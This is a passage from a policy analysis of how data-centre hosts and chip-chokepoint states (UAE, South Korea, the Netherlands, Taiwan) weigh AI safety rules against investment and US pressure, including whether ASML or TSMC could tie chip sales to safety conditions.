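The data centres did not deter Iran, and American ownership may have made them more attractive targets. The reasoning behind Taiwan's silicon shield never fit them well, because Iran loses nothing it needs when an Amazon data centre in the UAE stops working. It is harder to tell whether the data centres made the United States more willing to defend the Gulf, because it was already at war with Iran and had troops in the region.

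Investors mostly stayed. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported in June that speakers at a forum expected major companies not to "walk away". Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and said its plans were on schedule (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*). In November OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a stake in its next financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi that are unrelated to AI rules there.

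### How large is the cost of compliance?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. The model adds up twelve years of revenue and costs and the site's estimated value afterwards, discounting future money by about 6 percent a year. An American site is worth about $10 billion on this measure. The revenue estimates are very uncertain, but the differences between countries depend mostly on costs and delays.

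The model doesn't include the cost of complying with AI safety rules, so the last row of this table adds an invented figure. It assumes that the host state requires the operator to check its customers, keep records and pay for audits, and that this costs the operator $2 million a year for twelve years.

| Change | Loss in the site's value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
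| US state tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Customer checks, records and audits (invented) | $17 million |

Even if customer checks cost five times the invented figure, they would cost less than a three-month delay. They would matter still less at a larger site, because one ten times the size would spend roughly ten times as much on chips and power, but not ten times as much on customer checks.

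In the model, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5 percent more than an American one before the war, or about $350 million. A UAE rule could therefore have cost the developer roughly $40 million a year for twelve years without making the American site the better choice. A long war that delayed the project by a year, raised building costs and made insurance expensive would leave the UAE site worth 7.8 percent less than the American one, a gap of about $780 million. The UAE would then have a stronger motive to please developers, but saving them $17 million in paperwork would close little of that gap.

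If a data centre had to wait three months for the government to approve its safety plan before opening, the delay would cost about ten times as much as the customer checks. The power to shut down a site would worry an operator that earns nearly $200 million a month even more. So a host has good reason to avoid slow approvals and unpredictable shutdowns, but much less reason to avoid reporting duties.

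A host can also offer faster approval in exchange for safety work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments that can shorten approval times have considerable freedom to set conditions. In their model, opening six months late costs $353 million, so a host that saved a developer six months could ask for a good deal of safety work and still leave the developer better off.

These figures cover the cost to a data centre, not to the developer training a model there. A developer may care more about keeping its methods secret or releasing its model before a competitor does than about cost, so it could leave because of a rule that costs the data centre almost nothing.

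### What happened when data laws became stricter?

The best measurements of how laws affect data centre locations come from studies of privacy rules. Many countries restrict companies from sending residents' personal data abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tracked data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and rated each country's law from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). They used a language model to rate the laws, and a human reviewer agreed with its ratings on all 20 laws checked. By 2024, 71 countries had reached level 4, about as strict as EU law.

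The two researchers then compared openings before and after each country reached level 4, using countries that had not yet reached it, or never did, as the comparison group. After reaching level 4, countries opened an average of 0.68 more data centres a year. But this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of 38 percent to a rise of 81 percent.

The effect was clearer in the half of countries whose industries are closest to consumers and therefore probably handle more personal data. These countries opened about 1.3 more data centres a year, an increase of a third. The other half showed no measurable change. The increase is statistically significant on its own, but after a correction for testing several groups of countries, it is significant only if the influence of extreme values is also limited.

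Some further evidence suggests that the privacy laws caused the increase. Openings of cryptocurrency mining sites, which do not process personal data, did not rise after the laws changed. A general campaign to attract data centres would probably have increased those openings too. Stricter laws also had larger effects, although few countries had the strictest ones.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain the increase with a model in which the law requires a company to do a minimum share of its computing at home. Suppose a unit of computing costs $3 at home and $2 abroad (these prices are invented), and the law raises the home share from 20 to 50 percent. The average price rises from $2.20 to $2.50. If the company then cuts its total use from 100 units to 77, it still uses about 39 units at home, up from 20. A law can therefore reduce total computing while attracting data centres.

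An AI safety rule would not have this effect, because a developer cannot comply with a testing duty just by building a local data centre. The study shows that data centre investment can respond to law, but it is weak evidence on whether a safety rule would drive data centres away.

The researchers also looked only for data centres moving to other countries in the same region, and found no sign of it. They did not test for moves between distant regions, which they thought unlikely because users need servers nearby. But those moves are the most relevant here, because training runs serve no users and so are the easiest work to move to another continent.

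When Singapore paused new data centres, many developers built across the border in Johor instead. This shows that a host can drive data centres away by banning new ones, but a reporting duty is much less restrictive than a ban.

### Strict about chips, loose about models

Host states have accepted demanding rules when their supply of American chips depended on doing so. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, under a binding agreement that included assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had already begun to remove Chinese equipment and sell its investments in China. The agreement reportedly required G42 to check its customers and allowed Microsoft to seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

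The UAE's May 2025 agreement with the United States was much larger. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reported that it would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and that the security measures were still being developed that July. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs a little over 200 megawatts for about 100,000 chips, so 500,000 would need at least one gigawatt. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

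In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, after the United States raised concerns about smuggling to China.

These duties count against the idea that hosts must keep all their rules loose. They also help AI safety somewhat, because a data centre that keeps out spies is less likely to have a dangerous model stolen. But they mostly concern who can get the chips and what those recipients might pass on to China. The Microsoft agreement included a general commitment to responsible AI, but the published conditions on chips do not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report accidents.

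A host can therefore be strict on security and loose on model safety without contradicting itself. The UAE would lose its chips if it ignored American security demands, but nobody with similar power is demanding model tests. Egan lists "regulatory flexibility" among the advantages of undemocratic countries that want to build large data centres, but contrasts it mainly with American obstacles to getting permits and electricity, which a country can avoid without having weak AI safety rules.

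### Making data centres check their customers

A host could require data centre operators to verify the identity of any customer whose computing use exceeds a set threshold, much as banks must know their clients. Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme for the United States in 2023. Under it, operators would also keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They could do much of this from billing data, without looking at the customer's model.

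Suppose the threshold is South Korea's 10²⁶ calculations. A customer using all 50,000 chips at a 100-megawatt site might reach it in about 46 days. But the customer could do half the training at a site in Malaysia and half at one in Finland, and stay below the threshold at both. Regulators would notice only if the two countries shared their records.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that customers might move to providers abroad and wanted the United States to work with other governments to prevent this. The customers most likely to move are also the ones a regulator most wants to know about, just as tax evaders had the strongest reason to leave the havens that signed treaties. Even a rule that costs very little to comply with could drive them away, because they want to avoid being seen. A host that adopted the scheme alone might keep nearly all its business and still learn little about the most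 dangerous projects.

The size of this problem depends on where else developers could find enough chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity was in the United States and about 14 percent was in China, leaving little more than a tenth for everyone else. An American rule would have covered most of the places where a developer could train a frontier model. Malaysia or Finland, acting alone, could have covered very few. The Gulf could change this, since the UAE and Saudi Arabia together plan about 11 gigawatts of AI data centres. AI data centres worldwide may use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030.

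## Who presses these states to loosen their AI rules?

The UAE and Malaysia tightened their controls on chips because the United States wanted them to. Supplier states could also be under pressure to keep their AI safety rules loose. Foreign customers have a motive to apply that pressure, and a state's own chokepoint company or the power that protects it might too. All of them publicly tell governments what they want, but a request does not prove that a government changed its rules because of it.

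### What chip customers ask for

No chip buyer or AI developer is publicly known to have linked its purchases to a supplier state's AI safety law. A customer could make such a threat in private, but AI developers usually object publicly to laws they dislike. Google, for example, has warned that the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice risk slowing AI in Europe. It objected to slow approvals, departures from EU copyright law and requirements that could expose trade secrets. These objections concern building and selling AI in Europe, not how Google gets its chips.

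OpenAI (2025) was friendlier to South Korea. In a policy paper published three months before the AI Basic Act took effect, it called the country's mix of home-grown AI and foreign partnerships "both pragmatic and visionary." But OpenAI hopes to do business there and has reason to be polite, so the praise is weak evidence of what it thinks of the Act.

Buyers also have little bargaining power now. Chey Tae-won chairs both the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. "These days, whenever I meet someone, I hear them ask for memory," Chey said in April 2026, according to Financial News' *Chey Tae-won* (2026), and he predicted that the shortage would continue. A customer short of memory would be unwise to threaten to leave over South Korea's law, since its fines are so small.

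### Project Beethoven

A chokepoint company can make a stronger threat than its customers because it can build its next site in another country. In March 2024, people at ASML indicated that the company might expand outside the Netherlands. *Project Beethoven* (Houtzager, 2024) traces this to two complaints. ASML thought the state spent too little on infrastructure, and parties in the incoming government wanted to cut migration sharply, which would have made it harder for the company to hire engineers from abroad.

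The Dutch authorities responded that month with Project Beethoven, a package worth €2.51 billion for the region around Eindhoven, where ASML is based. According to the Government of the Netherlands, it included:

- €450 million for technical education up to 2030, and €80 million a year after that
- about €1.06 billion from national and regional budgets, mainly for roads and public transport
- €425 million towards nearly 20,000 homes, on top of 45,000 already planned
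- a study of shortages on the local power grid

The government also promised to propose tax incentives. In return, it expected ASML to keep investing in the Netherlands and to stay based there, including for tax purposes.

Beethoven is good evidence that fear of exit can make a supplier state act quickly. It also fits the model of exit, since ASML was talking about where to expand, not about closing existing factories. But the complaints were about migration, housing, transport and electricity, not AI rules, and the government responded by making the site more attractive instead of dropping a regulation. ASML needs thousands of engineers and housing for them, and the cost of an AI safety rule would be very small by comparison.

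### ASML and the AI Act

ASML did object to AI rules a year later. In July 2025 its chief executive and the heads of more than 40 other companies, including Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a "two-year clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they wanted to delay both the rules for high-risk uses and the duties on general-purpose models. They argued that a delay would show "innovators and investors around the world" that Europe was serious about competitiveness. This is an ordinary regulatory competition argument about attracting investment, not a warning that TSMC or Samsung would stop buying lithography machines.

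The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that the Commission refused. The duties on general-purpose models began that August as planned, but in November the Commission proposed the delay of up to 16 months for high-risk uses, which the EU has since adopted. The companies therefore got up to two-thirds of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses.

ASML probably had little influence on the Commission's decision to delay parts of the EU AI Act. In June, before ASML and other companies wrote to ask for a delay, the Commission had already said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the EU as already turning from regulation towards innovation. Large American technology companies had also been lobbying against the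 Act for longer than the European ones, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. But the American companies do not appear to have been the deciding influence either, because the duties on general-purpose models affect them most directly and the Commission did not delay those duties.

Two months after the letter, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the AI developer Mistral for a stake of about 11 percent, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, took an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee (ASML, 2025). Looser EU duties on general-purpose models could now make that stake more valuable, which gives ASML a clearer motive for opposing AI rules than fear of losing chipmakers.

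In May 2026 the chief executives of ASML, Mistral and five other European companies published a joint opinion piece in newspapers in eight countries. They wanted Europe's digital rules to work as "agile guardrails" instead of "rigid, detailed requirements" (ASML, 2026). They asked for freedom to set contract terms when sharing data, protection of intellectual property, and fewer overlapping rules on AI in industry. These are the concerns of companies that use AI in factories and products, and a duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities would hardly affect most of them.

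ASML sent these appeals to Brussels, since the Dutch government could not have suspended the AI Act.

### Working hours in South Korea

South Korea's chip industry has lobbied mainly about subsidies and working hours. The country generally limits the working week to 52 hours. In March 2025, an official of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry called on parliament to pass a chips act that allowed flexible hours so that young researchers could improve their skills, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Ahn Kihyun, executive director of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, wanted parliament to at least pass the rest of the support and deal with working hours separately, according to The Asia Business Daily. In October 2025, the Chamber of Commerce included support for chips and AI in a list of 30 bills it considered urgent.

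The pressure to soften the AI Basic Act came largely from internet companies. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, speakers including the head of the Korea Internet Corporations Association criticised the Act's rules on high-impact AI, its labelling requirements and the state's powers to investigate. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported a call for a grace period of two to three years. Officials soon planned to add exceptions to the investigation powers through the enforcement decree, according to the same newspaper's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

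The ministry later granted a grace period of at least a year on fines, which gave these companies much of what they wanted. Their complaints did not depend on South Korea's role as a maker of memory chips.

### The technology deals of October 2025

The US government has been much more open than chip customers about wanting looser AI rules abroad. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance rebuked Europe at a Paris summit, warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Associated Press, 2025). That October the United States put a milder version of this view into technology agreements with Japan and South Korea.

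Japan signed on 28 October. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments "intend to collaborate closely on promoting pro-innovation AI policy frameworks." In the same sentence, they plan on "ensuring the rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" for sensitive technology, such as export restrictions, and acknowledge the importance of strengthening these measures. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can leave it, normally with 180 days' notice.

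The South Korean deal followed a day later. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* presents both agreements as a way to "align regulatory and standards approaches." For South Korea, it also mentions plans to "reduce operational burdens for technology companies and digital application platforms," especially barriers to new ways of hosting data. This is a request for lighter rules, but on online platforms and data storage more than on tests of dangerous models.

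Both deals also affect the countries' AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models. The White House wants to refocus their partnerships with their American counterpart on standards and metrology, the science of measurement. In the Japanese memorandum, the partners share a mission "to promote AI innovation" by making AI secure and trustworthy. This change in focus could draw the institutes away from studying severe risks. It could also help regulators, who cannot enforce a safety test until someone works out how to measure what it tests for.

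According to the American Institute of Physics, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed both deals, said in Japan that week, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and that the United States wanted bilateral agreements instead. If that remains American policy, supplier states will find it harder to agree on a joint safety rule, which in the model was the least burdensome way for them to regulate.

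Neither deal visibly changed an AI law. Japan's law had been fully in force since September and had no penalties to remove. South Korea had already begun softening its Act in the spring. In December, after the deal, its ministry refused to suspend the duties altogether, and they took effect in January 2026. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration then advised American companies to check that they complied before launching AI products in the country, which suggests that Washington was not determined to stop the law.

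### Threats over digital rules

President Trump has made harsher demands about digital taxes and rules for online platforms. In August 2025 he threatened countries that had "Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" with tariffs and with export restrictions on American "Highly Protected Technology and Chips", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*. Such restrictions could affect even a state that controls a chokepoint. South Korea makes the memory for Nvidia's accelerators, but the United States could refuse to let it buy the finished product.

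Trump named no country when he threatened the tariffs, but Butler (2025), in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, thought the likely targets included two EU laws, one on competition between large platforms and one on illegal content. Trump's wording was broad enough to cover an AI safety law, though he didn't give one as an example.

Such threats have had mixed results. Canada had already dropped its digital tax in June 2025 to get a better trade deal. Britain kept its 2 percent tax and still got a deal. The European Commission replied to the August threat by saying that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate its economy, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

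Among the supplier states, South Korea has faced the most pressure of this kind. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, cited a new South Korean law on digital services as one reason for Trump's threat to raise tariffs on the country back to 25 percent, according to the Korea Economic Daily's *USTR Chief Greer*. He also complained about agriculture and about $350 billion of promised investment in the United States. His office cancelled a meeting with South Korean officials over the treatment of American technology companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, describes a complaint from Congress that South Korea's treatment of these companies endangers the alliance.

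This is the closest recorded case to the security version of the chokepoint argument. A supplier state heard from its protector's legislature that rules on American companies could weaken its protection, but the dispute was about platforms. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reported that when Greer's office added AI to its yearly list of South Korean trade barriers in March 2026, its complaint was about government purchasing. The office argued that American companies could not compete fairly for contracts to supply AI infrastructure.

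Seoul has tried to calm the dispute. It promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *USTR*, and it responded to the March list by offering further talks (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*). That promise still allows an AI safety rule that treats Korean and American developers alike, but it might conflict with a rule whose threshold is so high that only American models reach it.

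Even a small risk of tariffs could outweigh the benefits of a safety rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule is worth $50 million a year to a supplier state, as in the earlier model, and that the state sells the United States $100 billion of goods a year. An extra tariff of 10 percentage points would come to $10 billion a year. If the state's exporters absorbed half of it, they would lose $5 billion a year, and a 1 percent chance of that loss would cancel out the rule's benefit. Threatening a tariff is also far easier than building a rival to TSMC, since a president can do it in a social media post. A government that weighed its risks carefully should therefore worry more about Washington than about its chip customers.

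### Pax Silica and the statement signed beside it

Pax Silica is an American-led alliance on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, along with Australia, Israel and Singapore. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Netherlands and the UAE attended but did not sign. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, and the Netherlands and the EU in June. That brought the total to 24 signatories, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January and takes part in the meetings.

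The *Pax Silica Declaration* is non-binding and contains no request for looser AI rules. Its signatories want reliable suppliers, joint investment and better protection of sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control." On AI, they recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity. A signatory could pass a strict AI safety law without going against the declaration.

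The declaration is easy to confuse with the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate text that 35 governments signed at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* shows that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, was describing the joint statement when he told the summit on 25 June that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." Some of the statement's signatories, such as Bahrain, do not belong to Pax Silica.

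In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment." They want companies and citizens to be able to test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. The statement expresses aims, without setting deadlines or mentioning any existing law, and Japan, one of the signatories, had nothing to repeal. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations", which is stronger than what the governments signed.

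American officials also present Pax Silica as a campaign against regulation. Around the time India joined in early 2026, one of them said that the alliance would promote a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach to AI policy" and that the United States would resist "burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Members may therefore feel more pressure in meetings than from the declaration. So far, though, the alliance has achieved little. Bean supports it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but finds that, apart from the joint statement, it has produced little more of substance than a training programme and a shipping pilot in Panama.

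The Dutch government gave commercial and security reasons for joining Pax Silica, including more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that French officials objected to the EU's membership and described the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe. They worried about who would set the terms for the technology Europe depends on, a broader concern than the AI Act.

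### Does Washington want tighter exports and looser AI rules?

Critics could accuse the United States of asking the same states to be strict about exports and lax about AI safety. That accusation is true of Japan and less clearly true of the others.

| Supplier state | Has Washington asked for tighter export controls? | Has Washington asked for looser AI rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, in the October 2025 memorandum and in earlier talks on chip-making equipment | Yes, in the same memorandum |
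| South Korea | Yes, on memory sales to China and in the October 2025 deal | Partly; the deal seeks lighter rules for technology companies, mostly on platforms and data |
| Netherlands | Yes, repeatedly, over ASML's sales to China | Indirectly, through speeches and threats aimed at the EU |
| Taiwan | Yes, in trade talks | No public request found |

The two requests don't contradict each other if the aim is to keep American companies ahead. Export controls deny chips and machines to Chinese competitors, while foreign AI rules raise costs for American developers that sell abroad. In the Japanese memorandum, the governments also plan to promote exports of their AI "across the full stack", from hardware to applications. A Japanese requirement to test AI could hinder those exports, but a ban on selling equipment to China would not.

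The United States let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, so it has not been consistently strict about exports. It has also supported some restrictions on AI models. The month Helberg gave his speech, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. At the summit, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, to protect other countries from cyberattacks. So Washington is willing to restrict a model when it worries about who might use it, but much less willing to put binding duties on the developer. An executive order that Trump signed that June asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it rules out mandatory licences, as Tanner and colleagues explain. A supplier state that required safety tests by law would be going further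 than the United States, its protector.

Washington has also pushed much harder on exports than on AI rules. It applied US law to ASML's machines, and the MATCH Act would go further. On AI rules, it has relied on speeches and non-binding texts, and it has attached no known penalty to a supplier state's AI safety law. This may be because those laws cost American companies too little to be worth fighting. If so, Washington's response so far is a poor guide to how it would treat a law that cost them more.

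The pressure may also matter more for future laws than for existing ones. A South Korean minister who wanted to block the pending bill to limit AI agents could now cite the technology deal and the tariff dispute, and so could a Taiwanese ministry that preferred voluntary guidelines for its sector. If either did so on the record, that would be the first direct evidence that American pressure had weakened a supplier state's AI safety rules.

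## Could a chokepoint state attach safety conditions to what it sells?

If customers cannot replace a supplier, its government can ask more of them. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge says the Netherlands could use ASML's machines to cut any country off from advanced AI chips, an example of leverage that can far exceed a country's diplomatic weight. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that controlling a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider. They are advising middle powers, countries with real economic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. In *Taiwan Should Play Its Chips Card More Often*, Vaswani (2025) urged Taiwan to turn its lead in chips into diplomatic influence while it lasts.

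These writers mostly want states to use their leverage to keep access to AI or to win recognition. A state could also use its leverage for safety by refusing to supply buyers that don't meet a safety standard.

### From a lithography machine to an AI developer

About 25 people protested in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025 with PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They asked the Dutch government and ASML to limit sales to customers that commit to such a halt, accept checks by an independent commission and require the same of their own business customers. A milder version would replace the halt with safety standards. ASML could then limit sales to foundries whose AI chips go only to developers that test their models, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

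ASML does not sell to AI developers, so every company in between, from TSMC to Nvidia to the cloud company that rents out the chips, would have to pass on any safety condition.

| Sale | What the buyer would promise | Who could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML to foundry | Make AI chips only for approved designers | Dutch export officials, using production records | The records are abroad, and the same machines make phone chips |
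| Foundry to chip designer | Sell AI chips only to approved data centre owners | The foundry or an outside auditor | TSMC would be policing one of its biggest customers |
| Chip designer to data centre owner | Report where the chips are, and rent large amounts of computing only to approved developers | The designer, using a chip registry | Resale and smuggling |
| Data centre owner to developer | Test models, report incidents, prevent theft | A regulator or independent auditor | Judging whether the tests were good enough |

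The checks on chips resemble work that exporters already do. Sastry and colleagues explain that hardware suits this kind of control better than data or algorithms because large AI data centres are easy to detect, a supplier can withhold chips, and regulators can count them. They list an international registry of AI chips as one possible tool.

Neither ASML nor TSMC can judge whether a developer has tested a model properly, so a regulator would have to give them a list of approved developers. The Netherlands could avoid inventing a standard by approving any developer that meets the EU AI Act's duties for the largest models. A developer that sells nothing in Europe could still get chips by meeting the same duties voluntarily.

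The Dutch government would probably need new legislation to attach a safety condition to ASML's sales. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a company's headquarters or factories does not by itself give a government control. ASML's sales also depend on American law, as earlier disputes over China showed, so a Dutch licence would not guarantee a sale.

### Machines and chips already sold

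A foundry that rejected the condition would keep the machines it already had, so losing access to new ones would slow its growth without reducing its current output. Suppose it owns 100 machines and plans to buy 20 more a year. If ASML stopped selling to it, it would have 100 machines after two years instead of 140, or 29 percent fewer.

ASML could put more pressure on the foundry by refusing to service its machines. Dylan notes that ASML's engineers work alongside the machines at customers' factories, and that some of the work, such as replacing the wiring around part of the light source, depends on skills learned through experience. PauseAI also claims, without citing a source, that ASML can shut its machines down remotely. Even if it can, shutting down TSMC's machines would stop the production of phones and medical equipment along with AI chips. That harm would be so out of proportion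 to a missing safety report that few customers would believe the threat.

Nobody can realistically recall chips that are already in data centres, but a developer that lost access to new ones would still fall behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each have 100 units of computing power. One keeps buying chips and doubles its total every year. The other can buy no more, and a fifth of its original chips wear out or become useless each year. After one year it has 80 units to its competitor's 200, and after two years 60 to 400. However, losing access to new chips would not stop a developer that already had enough to do something dangerous.

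Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing rules remotely through hardware. Future chips could be built to need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and the regulator could let the licence expire if the developer broke the rules. This would give a supplier state some continuing leverage after the sale. But a hostile government or hacker might use the same mechanism to disable chips, and Sastry and colleagues say that some of the methods they discuss still need basic research.

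### When does a chokepoint give a state leverage?

Farrell and Newman call the use of such power "weaponised interdependence". Global networks tend to pass through a few hubs. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* summarises what a state that controls a hub can do: watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). For example, a government with power over SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, can learn who is paying whom and can exclude a country's banks.

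In AI, the ability to cut off supply and the ability to monitor what others are doing (the panopticon effect) belong partly to different states. The Netherlands could cut off chip production, but ASML's sales reveal only which factories have which machines. Taiwan can learn more, because TSMC knows how many chips it makes for each designer. Cloud companies know which developers rent large amounts of computing. A supplier state that wanted to reduce risk without threatening anyone could start by requiring companies to report large sales of AI chips. This would help regulators elsewhere find careless developers, although it would not stop those developers by itself.

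From interviews about the Dutch export controls, Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power must meet to get leverage over a leading power:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter.

The Netherlands easily meets the condition about substitutes. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, a method that stamps circuit patterns onto silicon instead of printing them with light, but the stamps wear out too quickly. Each of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet light sources has more than 450,000 parts, which suggests how hard the machine would be to copy.

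The United States could lose more than the Netherlands in dollars but less as a share of its economy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year without new machines cost the United States $100 billion and the Netherlands $20 billion. The American loss would be five times as large, but the American economy is more than 20 times the size of the Dutch one, so the Netherlands would lose over four times as much relative to its economy.

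The Netherlands fails the condition about retaliation, because ASML depends on American parts and the United States could also retaliate outside trade. One of Dylan's interviewees said that using ASML as a weapon would require more willingness to take risks than the Dutch had ever shown.

Taiwan's position is stronger on chips but weaker on everything else. TSMC's competitors would need years to replace its most advanced production, though its Arizona plants will slowly reduce American dependence on Taiwan. A complete halt in chip sales would be a disaster for both Taiwan and the United States. But Taiwan could hardly withstand retaliation from the United States, which supplies its weapons, and China would benefit from any break between the two.

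South Korea has less leverage over a single AI developer than over the whole industry. The industry could not do without memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, but one developer might manage. If its accelerators needed a tenth of the world's high-bandwidth memory, Micron, with 18 percent of the market, could in principle supply all of it, though it would have to sell less to other customers. South Korea would also risk US tariffs. Washington has already threatened them over disputes about digital services, which matter much less to it than memory.

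These conditions are hard to meet partly because they concern a contest between governments. Refusing a single company, by contrast, can cost the supplier very little, at least during a shortage. ASML makes about 70 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year. If it had orders for 90 and refused a customer that wanted 10, it would still sell all 70, and the customer would get none. If it had orders for only 75, the same refusal would leave it with orders for 65, and it would lose five sales. A state that wants to introduce a safety condition should therefore do so during a shortage.

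The US government could still retaliate against the supplier state during a shortage, however. To avoid that, the state would have to keep any safety condition modest enough for the US government to tolerate. If it asked only for what California already requires of large developers, most leading American developers would have almost nothing new to do. The condition would matter if California weakened its law, or if a developer elsewhere had no such duties.

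### Taiwan's chip curbs on South Africa

In 2025 Taiwan tried using its chip exports as leverage against a much weaker country, South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to leave the capital, Pretoria. Taiwanese officials believed South Africa was acting under Chinese pressure. On 23 September, Taiwan's economy ministry announced that exporters would need approval to ship 47 types of goods to South Africa, including memory, wafers and integrated circuits. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called it Taiwan's first use of its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

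The ministry withdrew the plan two days later. Taipei Times (2025) reported that South Africa had asked for negotiations, and that the approval requirement could not have taken effect until after a two-month notice period, so South African buyers never lost their supply. Taiwan had exported only about $4 million of the listed goods to South Africa the year before.

Taiwan met all three of Dylan's conditions here. An analyst quoted in African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) said there were very few substitutes for what Taiwan sold. Another warned that South African carmakers relied on the chips, whereas losing $4 million of exports would hardly have affected Taiwan. South Africa could have put pressure on the roughly 450 Taiwanese-owned factories there, but this would also have threatened about 40,000 local jobs.

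Taiwan's government says it reversed course quickly because the threat had worked and South Africa had agreed to talk. African Business reported a different reason: officials feared that political interference in chip sales would damage confidence in TSMC. Both could be true. If the second is right, it matters more for safety conditions, because it means a dispute over a tiny amount of trade could worry customers who had no part in it.

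Some buyers did draw that lesson. A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology news site, thought Taiwan had only postponed the curbs and advised businesses relying on Taiwanese chips to move towards mainland Chinese ones. In November, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, confirmed that export curbs were still "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Lin has also said that Taiwan doesn't want to weaponise semiconductors, according to a later Taipei Times article.

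A safety condition might alarm customers less than the South African curbs did. Those curbs punished one country over the status of an office, and no chip buyer could have avoided them by behaving better. If a published standard applied to every developer, customers would at least know how to keep their supply. Still, the episode suggests that the Taiwanese government is quick to back down when it thinks TSMC's reputation is at risk.

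### How controls encourage substitutes

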